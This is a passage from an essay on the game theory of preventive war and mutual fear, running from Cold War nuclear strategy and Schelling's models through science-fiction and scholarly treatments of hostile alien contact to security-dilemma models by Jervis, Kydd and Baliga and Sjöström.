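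The step from "war will come" to "it had better come early" depends on the same assumption. Suppose that a war now would kill 50 million people and a later one 200 million, and that nothing else matters. If the risk of the later war stays at 1 per cent a year, waiting leads to an average of 127 million deaths over a century, so striking now looks better. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but halves every decade, the average falls to 36 million and waiting looks better. Waiting is better whenever the total chance of a later war is below one in four, a level that a constant risk of 1 per cent a year reaches after 29 years.

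A strike must also end the danger, and defeating the Soviet Union would not have stopped other countries from building a bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Without a world government, the argument for attacking the first rival would have applied to the next. This may be why Russell and von Neumann, who agreed about little else in politics, both connected the use of force with world government.

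For two species, the later war might mean extinction. An 18 per cent chance of extinction is appalling, so a falling risk is not by itself enough reason to wait. But a strike could also lead to the attacker's extinction, if it failed and the victim retaliated with full force. If the chance of that were 20 per cent, a species that cared only about its own survival would do better to wait.

The yearly risk also depends partly on what the two sides do. Schelling thought that war by accident or panic becomes more likely in a crisis, when forces are on alert and each side fears the other may strike first. Threats of preventive war could therefore raise the risk that their supporters use to justify them.

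### Schelling's model of reciprocal fear

In 1958, Schelling concluded from a model of a householder and a burglar that fear between rational players does not build up gradually. If each player's fear kept adding to the other's, the risk of attack might grow even when neither did anything new.

He first tried adding up the suspicions. Let P₁ be the probability that the other side really prefers to attack, P₂ the probability that it thinks we really prefer to, P₃ the probability that it thinks we think it does, and so on. The overall probability of an attack would then be:

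1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

With ten layers of suspicion at 5 per cent each, the total is 40 per cent. Schelling rejected this formula because the probability of each layer is a separate guess, and a player can make the total as large as he likes by thinking of more layers. He wanted a model in which the higher layers followed from a few basic facts.

In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a war in which both attack is worth 0. A side that attacks alone gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*, where *h* is between 0 and 1. Each side also has a fixed probability, P, of attacking even when it should not, and both sides know both probabilities. If the other side means to wait, the expected payoffs are:

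- Wait: (1 − P) − P*h*
- Attack: (1 − P)*h*

Waiting is better as long as P is less than 1 − *h*. In Schelling's example, *h* is one half, so the limit is also one half.

Suppose one side's P stays at 20 per cent while the other's rises. When the rising P is just below 50 per cent, the game is still worth 0.25 to the more reliable side and 0.55 to the less reliable one. Just above 50 per cent, both sides attack and get 0, a change as abrupt as the one in the running example.

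Schelling got the same result when the two sides took turns, with a small chance of an irrational attack at every turn. If the total chance of such an attack over the coming turns exceeds the limit, whoever has the first turn attacks at once. This is a simple form of the inevitability argument. With a limit of one half and a 1 per cent chance per turn, the total passes the limit once the rival has 69 turns. If the chance halves every ten turns, the total never reaches the limit, however long the game. But in this version peace counts only if it lasts to the end, so the years of peace before an attack have no value.

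Fear grows by degrees only if the *probability* of an attack rises with it, as it may in nervous people. Suppose each of two armed men has a 5 per cent chance of shooting for no reason, plus half the chance he thinks the other has of shooting. Each chance then settles at 10 per cent. If each man instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 50 per cent, and if he adds all of it, they keep rising until shooting is certain. (The numbers are illustrative; Schelling described the idea in words and pointed to the equations.) A government can act like a nervous man even if all its members are calm. If its members would vote for war at different levels of danger, and absences affect the vote, greater danger raises the probability of a majority for war without making one certain.

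Warning systems can have the same effect, even without nervousness or voting. A system may miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and a side that feels in greater danger will sensibly accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. But each false alarm may lead it to attack, which puts the other side in greater danger, so the other side adjusts its own system too. Whether the danger levels off or keeps growing depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

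Even if the two sides' reactions to each other settle, both may end up less safe. Schelling found that two sides equally likely to attack deliberately could both be better off without warning systems, unless a surprise attack offered so much that only the chance of a warning deterred it. An agreement to be less jumpy would help, but neither side could check compliance, because it would depend on how long the other side's officers would wait to be sure they were under attack. He compared the two sides to armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, each afraid of meeting a burglar.

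Later models of fear between rivals drop the assumption that both sides know the basic danger.

### How second-strike forces removed the gain

Two nuclear rivals are much safer if each has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, because then neither needs to attack on suspicion. Schelling distinguished a balance in which either side can destroy the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first. Gunfighters in the Old West had the first kind, so each had a reason to draw early.

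If both sides in the running example have forces that no surprise attack can destroy, any war between them will be two-sided, and each will get −5 no matter who starts it.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | −5, −5 |
| **A strikes** | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

Striking is now worth −5 whatever B does. Waiting is worth 3 − 8p, which is better unless B is certain to strike, when the two are equal. The first-strike advantage is zero. Retaliation also deters a predator, because it removes the 4 points the predator would have gained by attacking a peaceful rival.

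In practice, retaliation is never certain. If each side has only an even chance of being able to retaliate, and otherwise the original payoffs apply, the strike threshold is about 64 per cent, still far above the 17 per cent in the game without retaliation. A chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack. This weakens the objection that a country already in ruins would have nothing to gain by hitting back, because the attacker has to be confident that the country will not do so anyway.

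Enough weapons have to survive an attack, and the number that survive depends on more than how many each side starts with. Schelling wrote that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one in ten chance of surviving. He also supposed that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the enemy needs just over 200 to get it below 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and with 800, more than 2,400. Larger arsenals on both sides can therefore be safer than smaller ones, because an attacker would need a bigger lead to strike with impunity.

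By this reasoning, a country should, surprisingly, protect its missiles before its cities, because a defence that saved half the missiles might prevent the war, while one that saved a city half the time would be little comfort. It should also want its enemy's weapons to be safe from attack. If only A had secure forces, B would strike first if it thought the chance of an attack by A was above about 62 per cent. If B's forces were also secure, it would never need to strike first. Schelling thought that the American navy should search hard for ways to detect submarines while hoping that no such ways existed.

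Deterrence also requires the attacker to know that the other side can retaliate, and to care about what it would lose. The victim must know whom to hit, which may be harder between stars than between two superpowers, and someone must survive to give the order. Meeting these conditions does not prevent a war that starts through madness or error, though secure forces give a government time to check an alarm before acting on it. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 article for *Air Force Magazine*, called for forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

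These forces arrived too late to explain why the United States rejected preventive war. Its first submarine armed with long-range nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960. As late as 1959, Schelling was referring readers who thought American retaliation was assured to Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which argued that it was not. In the early 1950s deterrence rested on the likelihood that a few Soviet bombs would get through. Korhonen argues that this was enough, because the loss of even one city would have been a disaster by any practical measure. Before 1949 the Soviet Union had no bomb, and the objections, which NSC 68 later set out, were that an attack might not win the war and that many people would think it wrong.

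### The war that did not come

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without ever making the nuclear attack that the advocates of preventive war feared, so anyone who had thought such an attack certain was wrong. Russell was also wrong that the only possibilities were war soon, war later or submission. Perkins points out that Russell himself had considered something like coexistence in October 1945, when he suggested that the United States might keep the bomb and protect countries that agreed not to build their own.

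But the world may have been lucky. In October 1960, the rising moon set off a false warning of a missile attack at an American radar station in Greenland. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. Schelling had warned against taking comfort from such escapes, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

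The absence of nuclear war so far is only modest evidence about the yearly risk. If the risk had been 5 per cent every year since the first Soviet test, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years to 2026 would have been about 2 per cent, so a constant risk that high is hard to believe. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 46 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether the risk was 1 per cent or almost nothing, even though a 1 per cent yearly risk would make nuclear war probable over a century.

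It is also a single case, and one fairly favourable to waiting. The Americans and Russians could read each other's newspapers, had just fought a war on the same side, and knew from their own experience what the other feared losing. When the argument was most heated, neither could have wiped out the other in a single blow.

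## Aliens as a threat and humans as a threat to aliens, 1945 to the early 2010s

The Americans and Russians knew a good deal about each other, but science fiction writers had already imagined the problem between strangers. In Murray Leinster's story *First Contact*, which appeared in May 1945, three months before Hiroshima, a human ship meets an alien one near the Crab Nebula. The two crews work out a code and get on rather well, and each would like the other's technology. "You are a good guy," an alien tells his human friend. "Too bad we must kill each other." Neither crew dares to leave, because the other might follow it and learn where its species lives, and neither captain wants to gamble on an attack.

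The crews solve the problem by swapping ships. Each disables the tracking equipment on its own ship, removes anything that points to its home world, and flies home in the other's. Neither has to trust the other to switch off its trackers, because each crew disables the ones the other will carry home. Each also gets the technology it wanted. To force the deal, the humans board the alien ship and threaten to blow up the atomic power packs in their suits, then learn that the aliens visiting the human ship have just made the same threat and proposed the same plan.

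A crew could still hide a beacon in the ship it gives away. The larger limitation is that the swap protects a secret, and humanity may no longer have one. As Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) point out in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, anyone within 100 light-years could already have picked up our earliest radio broadcasts, and anyone within 50 could have watched our television. (A light-year is the distance light travels in a year.)

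The Soviet writer Ivan Yefremov answered Leinster in *The Heart of the Serpent* (1958), whose characters discuss the American story and reject its suspicion. They think that people able to travel between the stars must have outgrown war. That view was optimistic even in 1958, since the rocket that had put Sputnik into orbit the year before was designed to carry a hydrogen bomb.

### Probes that destroy whatever they hear

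In 1963 Fred Saberhagen began publishing stories about the Berserkers, machines that roam the galaxy destroying life. If such machines can build copies of themselves from local materials, a species needs far fewer resources to strike, and the machines will carry on even if their makers change their minds or die out. In *Xenology*, the novelist and scientist David Brin distinguishes Saberhagen's idea that a civilisation might release them by accident from Gregory Benford's idea that a paranoid species might send them out to stop competitors from arising. Benford's version extends Hobbes's anticipation to rivals that do not exist yet. His probes wait for new radio traffic and then bomb its source.

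Brin's 1983 paper on the "Great Silence", the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, treated deadly probes as a serious possible explanation. Many other explanations have to hold for nearly every species. If most civilisations lose interest in space, for example, a single exception could still fill the galaxy, whereas the deadly-probe explanation needs only one species to build them. An anonymous lecture summary of *The 'Great Silence'* uses a hypothetical rate of one paranoid species in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one paranoid species among 10,000 civilisations would be about 63 per cent, and a million civilisations would probably include about a hundred. Brin found the scenario consistent with all the known facts, but this is weak evidence for it, because an empty galaxy would be just as quiet.

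The main difficulty is that probes thorough enough to silence everyone else must have missed humanity. In *Hunters in the dark*, a conference poster on the game theory of deadly probes, Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) concluded that if such probes could destroy civilisations elsewhere, even those that multiplied slowly would very likely have found and destroyed humanity by now.

How long a civilisation survives depends partly on what triggers an attack. A probe that reacts only to radio cannot set out until a signal reaches it. If it then travels at nearly the speed of light, its target survives for about two years after first transmitting for every light-year between them.

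| Distance to the nearest probe | Years from first broadcast to destruction | Average number of civilisations we could hear now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 20 | 0.02 |
| 100 light-years | 200 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 | 2 |

If the probes were 10 light-years away, we would already be dead, and if they were 1,000 light-years away, we would expect to hear a couple of neighbours they had not yet reached. Only the middle case comfortably fits both the silence and our survival, and in that case we would have about another century. Deadly probes can therefore keep a galaxy silent without having reached us, but only if their spacing happens to suit the rate at which new civilisations appear.

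### Weapons that arrive just behind the warning

In Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski's novel *The Killing Star* (1995), aliens destroy almost all of humanity by hitting its worlds with objects moving at close to the speed of light, with no need for self-replicating machines. In the novel's argument, the motive for attack follows from the weapon, because any species that can travel that fast can wreck a planet by using a ship as a bomb. A ship of 1,000 tonnes at 90 per cent of the speed of light carries the energy of about 28 million megatons of TNT, thousands of times the combined yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

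The victim would also get little warning. A ship launched from ten light-years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about five weeks after the light from its launch. If the planet first saw the ship by light that left it one light-day away, it would have about a quarter of an hour before the ship arrived.

Pellegrino and Zebrowski add three assumptions about aliens: they will care more about their own survival than about ours, they will not have come to dominate their planet by being meek, and they will assume the same about us. The third assumption puts both species in the position of Schelling's householder and burglar, with weapons that leave no time to talk. Liu Cixin's dark forest argument later drew on a similar suspicion.

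But the speed of the weapons also weakens the case for using them. If both sides launch before either attack lands, both species die. Striking offers no protection against an attack already on its way, and a species whose rival is ten light-years away cannot know what that rival has done in the past ten years. A strike helps only if the rival has not yet launched but later would. The novel's argument is therefore for prevention rather than preemption, and it depends on a forecast of what the rival will become. It also depends on the strike leaving no survivors on ships or distant colonies. Korhonen later tried to estimate the risk that some would survive.

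### Why a kind species might destroy us

Aliens could make the same forecast about humanity. Baum and his co-authors describe how this might happen even if the aliens are not selfish. They contrast a selfish civilisation, which values only its own members' interests, with a universalist one, which gives equal weight to the same good wherever it occurs. Universalist aliens that value civilisations might see humanity expanding fast and wiping out other species on Earth, and conclude that humans would do the same to civilisations elsewhere.

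Concern for other civilisations can make a species more willing to destroy one. Suppose a species values every civilisation equally, including ours, and thinks there is some chance that humanity will one day destroy ten others. Destroying humanity loses one civilisation for certain, while leaving it alone loses, on average, ten civilisations multiplied by that chance. By its own values, the species does better to strike if the chance is above 10 per cent. If it thinks a hundred civilisations are in danger, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

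Baum and colleagues think aliens could come to a view similar to that of some humans, who already argue that the Earth's ecosystems would be better off without people. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), humans are appalled by a species that eats most of its own conscious children, and want to stop it by force. They then meet a stronger species that is just as appalled that humans let their own children suffer pain.

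The attack that the paper calls preemptive would be preventive, since humanity is in no position to attack anyone. It is most likely to come early in a civilisation's expansion, because a species is easier to destroy on one planet than on fifty. Humanity may just be reaching that stage. Its greenhouse gases are changing the makeup of Earth's atmosphere, which distant astronomers could detect from the planet's light.

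A universalist species would also regard humanity's destruction as a loss, so it should prefer any remedy that leaves humans alive. It could send a warning, or keep watch and intervene only if humans tried to leave the solar system. Brin's paper lists the possibility that others consider us dangerous as a reason for quarantine. The case for killing us therefore depends on the aliens doubting that we can change or that they could contain us later. A species far ahead of us should find containment fairly easy if it is nearby. One 50 light-years away, with ships that reach a tenth of the speed of light, would see us as we were 50 years ago and need 500 years to get here. It would have to guess what humanity will be like 550 years after its latest observation.

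Baum and colleagues give no probability for any of this, but they offer advice. Early messages should perhaps contain only mathematics, because details of human biology could help a hostile species design a weapon. Messages should not show how much damage we have done to the Earth, but they should not deny it either, in case the aliens already know. They also advise humanity to limit its growth and its greenhouse gas emissions, although they acknowledge that there may be much stronger reasons for cutting emissions. Cutting them now would affect only what later observers see, since the light from two centuries of industry has already left Earth.

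The economist Robin Hanson (1996) had reached the opposite conclusion in *low profile*, a post to an online mailing list. He thought a civilisation afraid of attack should probably expand as aggressively as possible. By the time an attacker arrived, the home system might have sent out a billion probes, and a larger economy would have a better chance of catching up with its enemies' technology. Staying quiet would require strict policing, because anyone who made a noise would endanger everybody.

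Expansion makes an attack more likely but less likely to be fatal. Suppose a quiet species has a 5 per cent chance of suffering an attack, which would destroy it, while an expanding one has a 20 per cent chance but survives four attacks in five. The expanding species then has a 4 per cent chance of being destroyed, slightly lower than the quiet one's 5 per cent. If the only attackers are universalists who leave quiet species alone, staying quiet is safer. Hanson called his conclusion an intuition and wanted somebody to test it with a simulation.

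His post also describes difficulties for the attacker. A noisy newcomer may be bait, set by a stronger civilisation to see who attacks. And if several species would benefit from the newcomer's destruction, each would rather another took the trouble and the risk. Suppose each species gains 3 points if the newcomer is destroyed, and any that attacks loses 1 point. If they all follow the same strategy and cannot coordinate, then in equilibrium each attacks with some probability. With two species, the chance that neither attacks is 1 in 9. With ten, the chance that none attacks is about 3 in 10. A newcomer may therefore be a little safer in a crowded galaxy than in one with only two other species, at least if those species are not desperate.

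### How often to send a signal

For humanity, the practical decision so far has been whether to announce itself. Astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly listen, and if everyone only listens, nobody hears anything. De Vladar (2012), in *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, modelled the decision as a game. Let *c* be the cost of broadcasting, *R* the reward for two-way contact and *e* the harm a hostile species does if it hears us before we hear it. Detecting a signal is worth 1 point, and listening without broadcasting saves *c*. The payoffs to us are:

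| | They only listen | They broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| **We only listen** | 0 | 1 + *c* |
| **We broadcast** | −*c* if they are peaceful, −*c* − *e* if hostile | *R* |

In one of his sets of numbers, *c* is 1, *R* is 200 and *e* is 1,000. If half of all civilisations are hostile, broadcasting is the better choice only when more than 72 per cent of the others broadcast. That threshold falls to 34 per cent if one in ten is hostile, and to 5 per cent if one in a hundred is.

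De Vladar calls the game against a hostile species a prisoner's dilemma in which only mutual silence is stable, but that is true only when *R* is smaller than 1 + *c*. With the numbers above, we get 200 by answering a broadcaster and only 2 by staying quiet, so the game is an assurance game in which mutual broadcasting is also stable. The silence could then come from distrust, and a few broadcasts might end it.

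Nobody knows how many civilisations are hostile or how many broadcast, so de Vladar treats every possible proportion as equally likely. He concludes that we should broadcast to a fraction of stars equal to about 2(*c* + 1)/*e*, so doubling the possible harm, *e*, halves the fraction. Oddly, once the reward, *R*, exceeds a sixth of *e*, the formula no longer applies and we should not broadcast at all. He argues that larger rewards make it less urgent to spend money on broadcasting.

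The odd result seems to come from his method. He looks for the frequency of broadcasting at which we do equally well whether or not conditions favour it, rather than the one with the highest average payoff. On the same assumptions, a species that wanted the highest average payoff would never broadcast while *R* was below about half of *e*, and would always broadcast above that. A greater prize would then favour broadcasting, as one would expect.

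De Vladar estimates that a broadcasting programme would cost up to about a billion euros and that exploitation by aliens would do about ten trillion euros of harm, ten times a disputed estimate of the cost of the Iraq war. With these figures, the formula allows messages to between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 stars, or 10 to 100 of the million stars in a detailed survey. But ten trillion euros was less than a fifth of world output in 2012, a very low figure for alien conquest. If the loss were a thousand times greater, the formula would allow less than one message per million stars.

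He compares the messages to a portfolio of investments. An investor whose stake in one company becomes worthless still has the others, but a species destroyed by one hostile listener gets nothing from the friendly ones.

### What a hostile species would gain

De Vladar thinks there is little reason to fear broadcasting anyway, because aliens would probably have different needs from ours and it would be absurd to cross interstellar space for one or two resources. The lawyer William Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, agrees that an advanced civilisation could get materials more easily by recycling and by mining around its own star. Baum and his co-authors add that anyone capable of the journey should already have solved the problems of food and labour. They make an exception for a species that expands as fast as it sustainably can, which might consume the Earth's resources and destroy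 humanity if we got in the way.

In Hobbes's terms, these replies address competition but not diffidence. A species that wants nothing from us may still fear us, and Lane argues that self-preservation could lead it to strike. He suggests that a civilisation that expects to live almost for ever might feel about a danger a million years away as we do about one a century away. A species with no reason to come here also has little trade to lose, which keeps the strike threshold low.

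A better reply is that an old hostile species has had plenty of time to act. Brin cites a calculation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos that settlers moving slowly from star to star could fill the galaxy in 60 million years. The Earth had only simple microbes for about two billion years, and a species that wanted to prevent competitors could have sterilised it without resistance, but none did. In a passage of his own paper quoted by Science Frontiers, Brin imagines a kinder reason for the quiet, a nursery "wherein adults speak softly".

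The Earth's long history is good evidence against nearby species that attack every living planet or settle every available one, but much weaker evidence against a species that waits for signs of technology. Our radio signals have crossed only a few millionths of the galaxy's disc, so most of its possible inhabitants have had nothing to react to. Waiting makes little sense for a species motivated only by fear, since it could attack while a planet has only microbes, which cannot retaliate. It makes more sense for a species that wants to save effort, because most living planets may never produce a rival, or for one that would rather not kill anyone until it feels it must. The reply based on Earth's history is therefore least reassuring about the benevolent species that Baum and colleagues describe.

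## How fear makes peaceful rivals fight: models since 1978 and experiments since 2013

Both captains in Leinster's *First Contact* wanted peace, but neither could see a safe way to leave. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained how governments get into a similar position. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but governments can rarely do the equivalent, because many of the steps that make one country safer make others less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma.

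Before 1914, for example, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He was right about Berlin, but Jervis points out that the British often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were.

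Jervis also found a British army memorandum from 1903 that is almost a payoff table. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain an advantage if it alone built one, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both did, they would have spent a good deal of money to end up where they started. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

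### Attack, defence and telling them apart

After describing all this, Jervis wrote that the obvious question was "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that countries are hard to destroy. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely let an aggressor show its intentions first. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger if it had waited, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. A species that lives on one planet is in something like Austria's position. Spreading to other planets would help, although Jervis warns that a state that becomes safe by being stronger than everyone else will frighten them.

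The rest of his answer depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he splits into two questions. One question is how much a country must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose A adds 10 units of weapons and B can offset them with 5, which A can offset with 2.5, and so on. Together they never add more than 20 units. But if it takes 12 units to offset 10, each response is bigger than the last and the arms race has no natural end. The other question is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces one already has, which is the first-strike advantage again.

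The other variable is whether weapons for attack can be told apart from weapons for defence. Jervis quotes a nineteenth-century Philadelphia newspaper, which argued that hidden knives and sword canes were useless for defence and so anyone who carried one "has prepared himself for homicide." If countries can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, a peaceful country can arm itself without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys.

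| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | Peaceful states alarm each other, but can usually all be fairly safe |
| **Weapons look different** | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may be easy | Peaceful states are safe and aggressors are conspicuous |

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left-hand cell, but only because its leaders misjudged the technology. They expected a short war in which the side that moved first would win. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an enormous advantage. He argues that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can therefore be as dangerous as an actual advantage.

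The ships in *The Killing Star* are weapons whatever their owners intend. Two species with such ships would also be in the top left-hand cell, and in their case the belief might be correct. They could move towards the right of the table by making sure that no single attack could destroy them. Moving down would be harder. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, think there is little practical distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, even on Earth. Jervis himself accepted that nobody could have told them apart in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914.

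### Showing that one is peaceful

A peaceful state might still escape the dilemma if it could prove that it was peaceful. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, studied an arms race between states that may be greedy or may want only security. Each state is unsure of the other's motives and of how frightened the other is. Kydd showed that it can be rational for both sides to grow more suspicious during an arms race, because a rival that builds weapons is more likely to be greedy than one that does not. Other scholars had often attributed this suspicion to psychological bias.

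A state can reassure a rival by not building weapons. Kydd found that weak states, and states that would suffer badly from an arms race or a war, are especially likely to hold back in order to show that they are harmless. The gesture has to carry some risk, because an aggressor would also be willing to make a concession that had no military importance.

How much risk is enough? Kydd answered this in a later model, which Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested in a laboratory. Two players choose twice whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows whether it is peaceful or hostile itself but not what the other is. These are the second-round payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used, in units of about 33 cents:

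| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Peaceful player defects** | 2 | 1 |
| **Hostile player cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Hostile player defects** | 3 | 1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by a stake, *s*. Let *t* be the probability that the partner is peaceful. First-round cooperation is fully convincing only if peaceful players cooperate and hostile ones do not, so the stake has to satisfy both kinds of player:

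- A hostile player gains *s* by defecting at once. If it pretends to be peaceful instead, it gains 2 in the second round, provided that its partner is peaceful. It will therefore show itself if *s* is more than 2*t*.
- A peaceful player that cooperates gains *s* + 2 if its partner is peaceful and loses *s* if its partner is hostile. It will take the risk if *t*(*s* + 2) is more than (1 − *t*)*s*. When *t* is below one half, this means that *s* must be less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

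The second limit is always higher than the first, so some stake will always separate the peaceful from the hostile, however little the two sides trust each other. Kydd drew the optimistic conclusion that states which really want only security can always find a way to reassure each other. But the range of stakes that will work becomes very narrow when trust is low:

| Chance that the partner is peaceful | Stakes that separate the two kinds |
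|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.67 to 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0200 to 0.0204 |

Two species that each gave the other a 1 per cent chance of being peaceful would have to get the size of the first gesture right to within about 2 per cent. They would also have to agree on what the payoffs were.

The lower limit on the first round's stakes is an even bigger problem when the second round decides survival. If a third of all species are peaceful, a cooperative gesture is evidence of peaceful intent only if the first round's stakes are at least two-thirds as high as the second's, and no sane species would risk two-thirds of its population to test a stranger. A longer series of exchanges could start with small stakes and raise them gradually, but a patient enemy could cooperate until the stakes were high enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

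### How a few aggressors can frighten everyone

In Kydd's 1997 model, peaceful states have no reason to arm if greedy ones are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström point out that this result depends on sorting states into a few separate kinds. In their own model, players differ by degree, and a tiny chance of meeting an aggressor can make everybody arm. They write mainly about buying weapons but suggest that the same game can describe a decision to attack.

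Suppose that peace is worth 0 to each of two players. Attacking has a cost, *c*, which may be money or a bad conscience, and which only the attacker knows. A player that attacks alone gains 1 point before paying this cost, and a player that waits while the other attacks loses 21. If *p* is the probability that the other side attacks, the expected payoffs are:

- Attack: (1 − *p*) − *c*
- Wait: −21*p*

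A player does better by attacking when *p* is above (*c* − 1)/20, its strike threshold. Suppose *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, so thresholds are spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.95. (The numbers are invented, but the payoffs have the form that Baliga and Sjöström use.) A player with a negative threshold attacks even if it is sure the other side will wait, and the chance of meeting such a player is 5 per cent.

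The other 95 per cent would all prefer peace. But everyone knows there is at least a 5 per cent chance of an attack, so players with thresholds between 0 and 5 per cent will attack too. That raises the chance of an attack to 10 per cent, which is enough to make players with thresholds between 5 and 10 per cent attack, and so on until everybody attacks after 20 steps.

If costs instead run from 0 to 40, thresholds are spread evenly from −0.05 to 1.95. Only 2.5 per cent of players then attack unconditionally, and each step adds half as many new attackers as the one before.

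| Step of reasoning | Thresholds from −0.05 to 0.95 | Thresholds from −0.05 to 1.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% attack | 2.5% attack |
| 2 | 10% | 3.75% |
| 3 | 15% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 50% | just under 5% |
| 20 | 100% | just under 5% |

The process stops at 5 per cent because the players' thresholds are more spread out, so fewer players are just above any given level of danger. Nearly half the players have thresholds above 1, so they would not attack even if they were certain that the other side would. Baliga and Sjöström rule out such players. In their model, if costs are spread evenly, fear always leads everyone to attack, however rare the unconditional attackers are. If the gain from attacking alone in the first example were 0.2 instead of 1, only 1 per cent of players would attack unconditionally, but everyone would still end up attacking, after 42 steps instead of 20.

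The spread of fear can also stop without any pacifists, if few enough players are almost aggressive. Suppose that 5 per cent attack unconditionally and that everyone else has a threshold of between 20 and 95 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of attack is too low to make anyone else attack, so the fear does not spread. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because everyone would attack if they expected the others to, but the few aggressors no longer make it inevitable.

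Schelling had wanted a model like this, in which every layer of suspicion follows from the first. But it requires each player to know how the other's threshold was drawn, follow the argument for 20 steps, and count on the other to do the same. Two species that had just met would know almost nothing about each other's thresholds. That ignorance might be just as frightening, but this model does not describe it.

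Baliga and Sjöström show that fear cannot spread to everyone if one side's preferences are public, because the other side then doesn't have to wonder what that side will do out of fear. A species that could make its preferences known might therefore help keep the peace even if its rival's preferences remained completely hidden.

### What talk can do

Baliga and Sjöström also asked whether the players could avoid this by talking first. They consider only cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly change the payoffs. It is hard to see how this could help, since every player wants the other to hold back and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. If all of them send the same message, nobody learns anything.

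Their solution depends on players in the middle, who care most about doing whatever the other side does. Each player announces that it is a dove or a hawk:

- Players with low costs, including all the unconditional attackers, say "dove" and attack anyway.
- Players with somewhat higher costs say "hawk". If the other side also says "hawk", both wait, because only players who are willing to keep the peace ever say it.
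- Players with high costs say "dove", and wait if the other side says "dove" too.

If one player says "hawk" and the other "dove", both attack. Players in the middle accept this because by saying "hawk" they at least know what will happen. The worst aggressors prefer to pose as doves, since that gives them the best chance of finding a victim who is waiting. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect.

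The honest doves know they may be dealing with someone like that, but they still wait. The players who say "hawk" are no longer in the group that says "dove", which leaves a gap in that group's thresholds. The gap stops fear from spreading, just as the gap between 0 and 20 per cent did above.

Talk helps more when unconditional attackers are rarer. In the example with costs from 0 to 20, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations gives a 35 per cent chance that neither side attacks, compared with no chance without talk. The chance of peace rises to 52 per cent if only 1 per cent of players attack unconditionally, and to 77 per cent if only one in a thousand does. Baliga and Sjöström proved that it approaches 100 per cent as these players become rarer. There are also equilibria in which players ignore the messages, so talk has no effect.

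This makes talk more useful against fear than it first appears, but talk does nothing about greed. Baliga and Sjöström say their results about talk do not apply to decisions to start a war if the players think moving first gives a large advantage, because the game is then more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. That seems to describe two species that could each wipe out the other with one surprise attack. Talking would also require them to understand each other and to stay out of range of each other's weapons long enough to exchange messages.

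In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), Baliga and Sjöström found that rivals' fear of each other escalates and makes them more aggressive when a conflict would do little damage and the first-mover advantage is large. Otherwise, a player that expects its rival to be tough has more reason to back down. So the fear of war should make two species more careful if any war would ruin both, but more likely to fight if the one that strikes first would escape almost unharmed.

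### When each side sees something slightly different

Fear can also lead to war when neither side doubts that the other has normal preferences. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, two groups remain at peace until one attacks, and each has its own very accurate but imperfect estimate of how much peace is worth. Each group attacks if its estimate falls below a threshold. A group whose estimate is right at the threshold cannot tell whether the other's is slightly higher or slightly lower, so it thinks the other is about equally likely to wait or attack. It will wait only if waiting is better at those odds.

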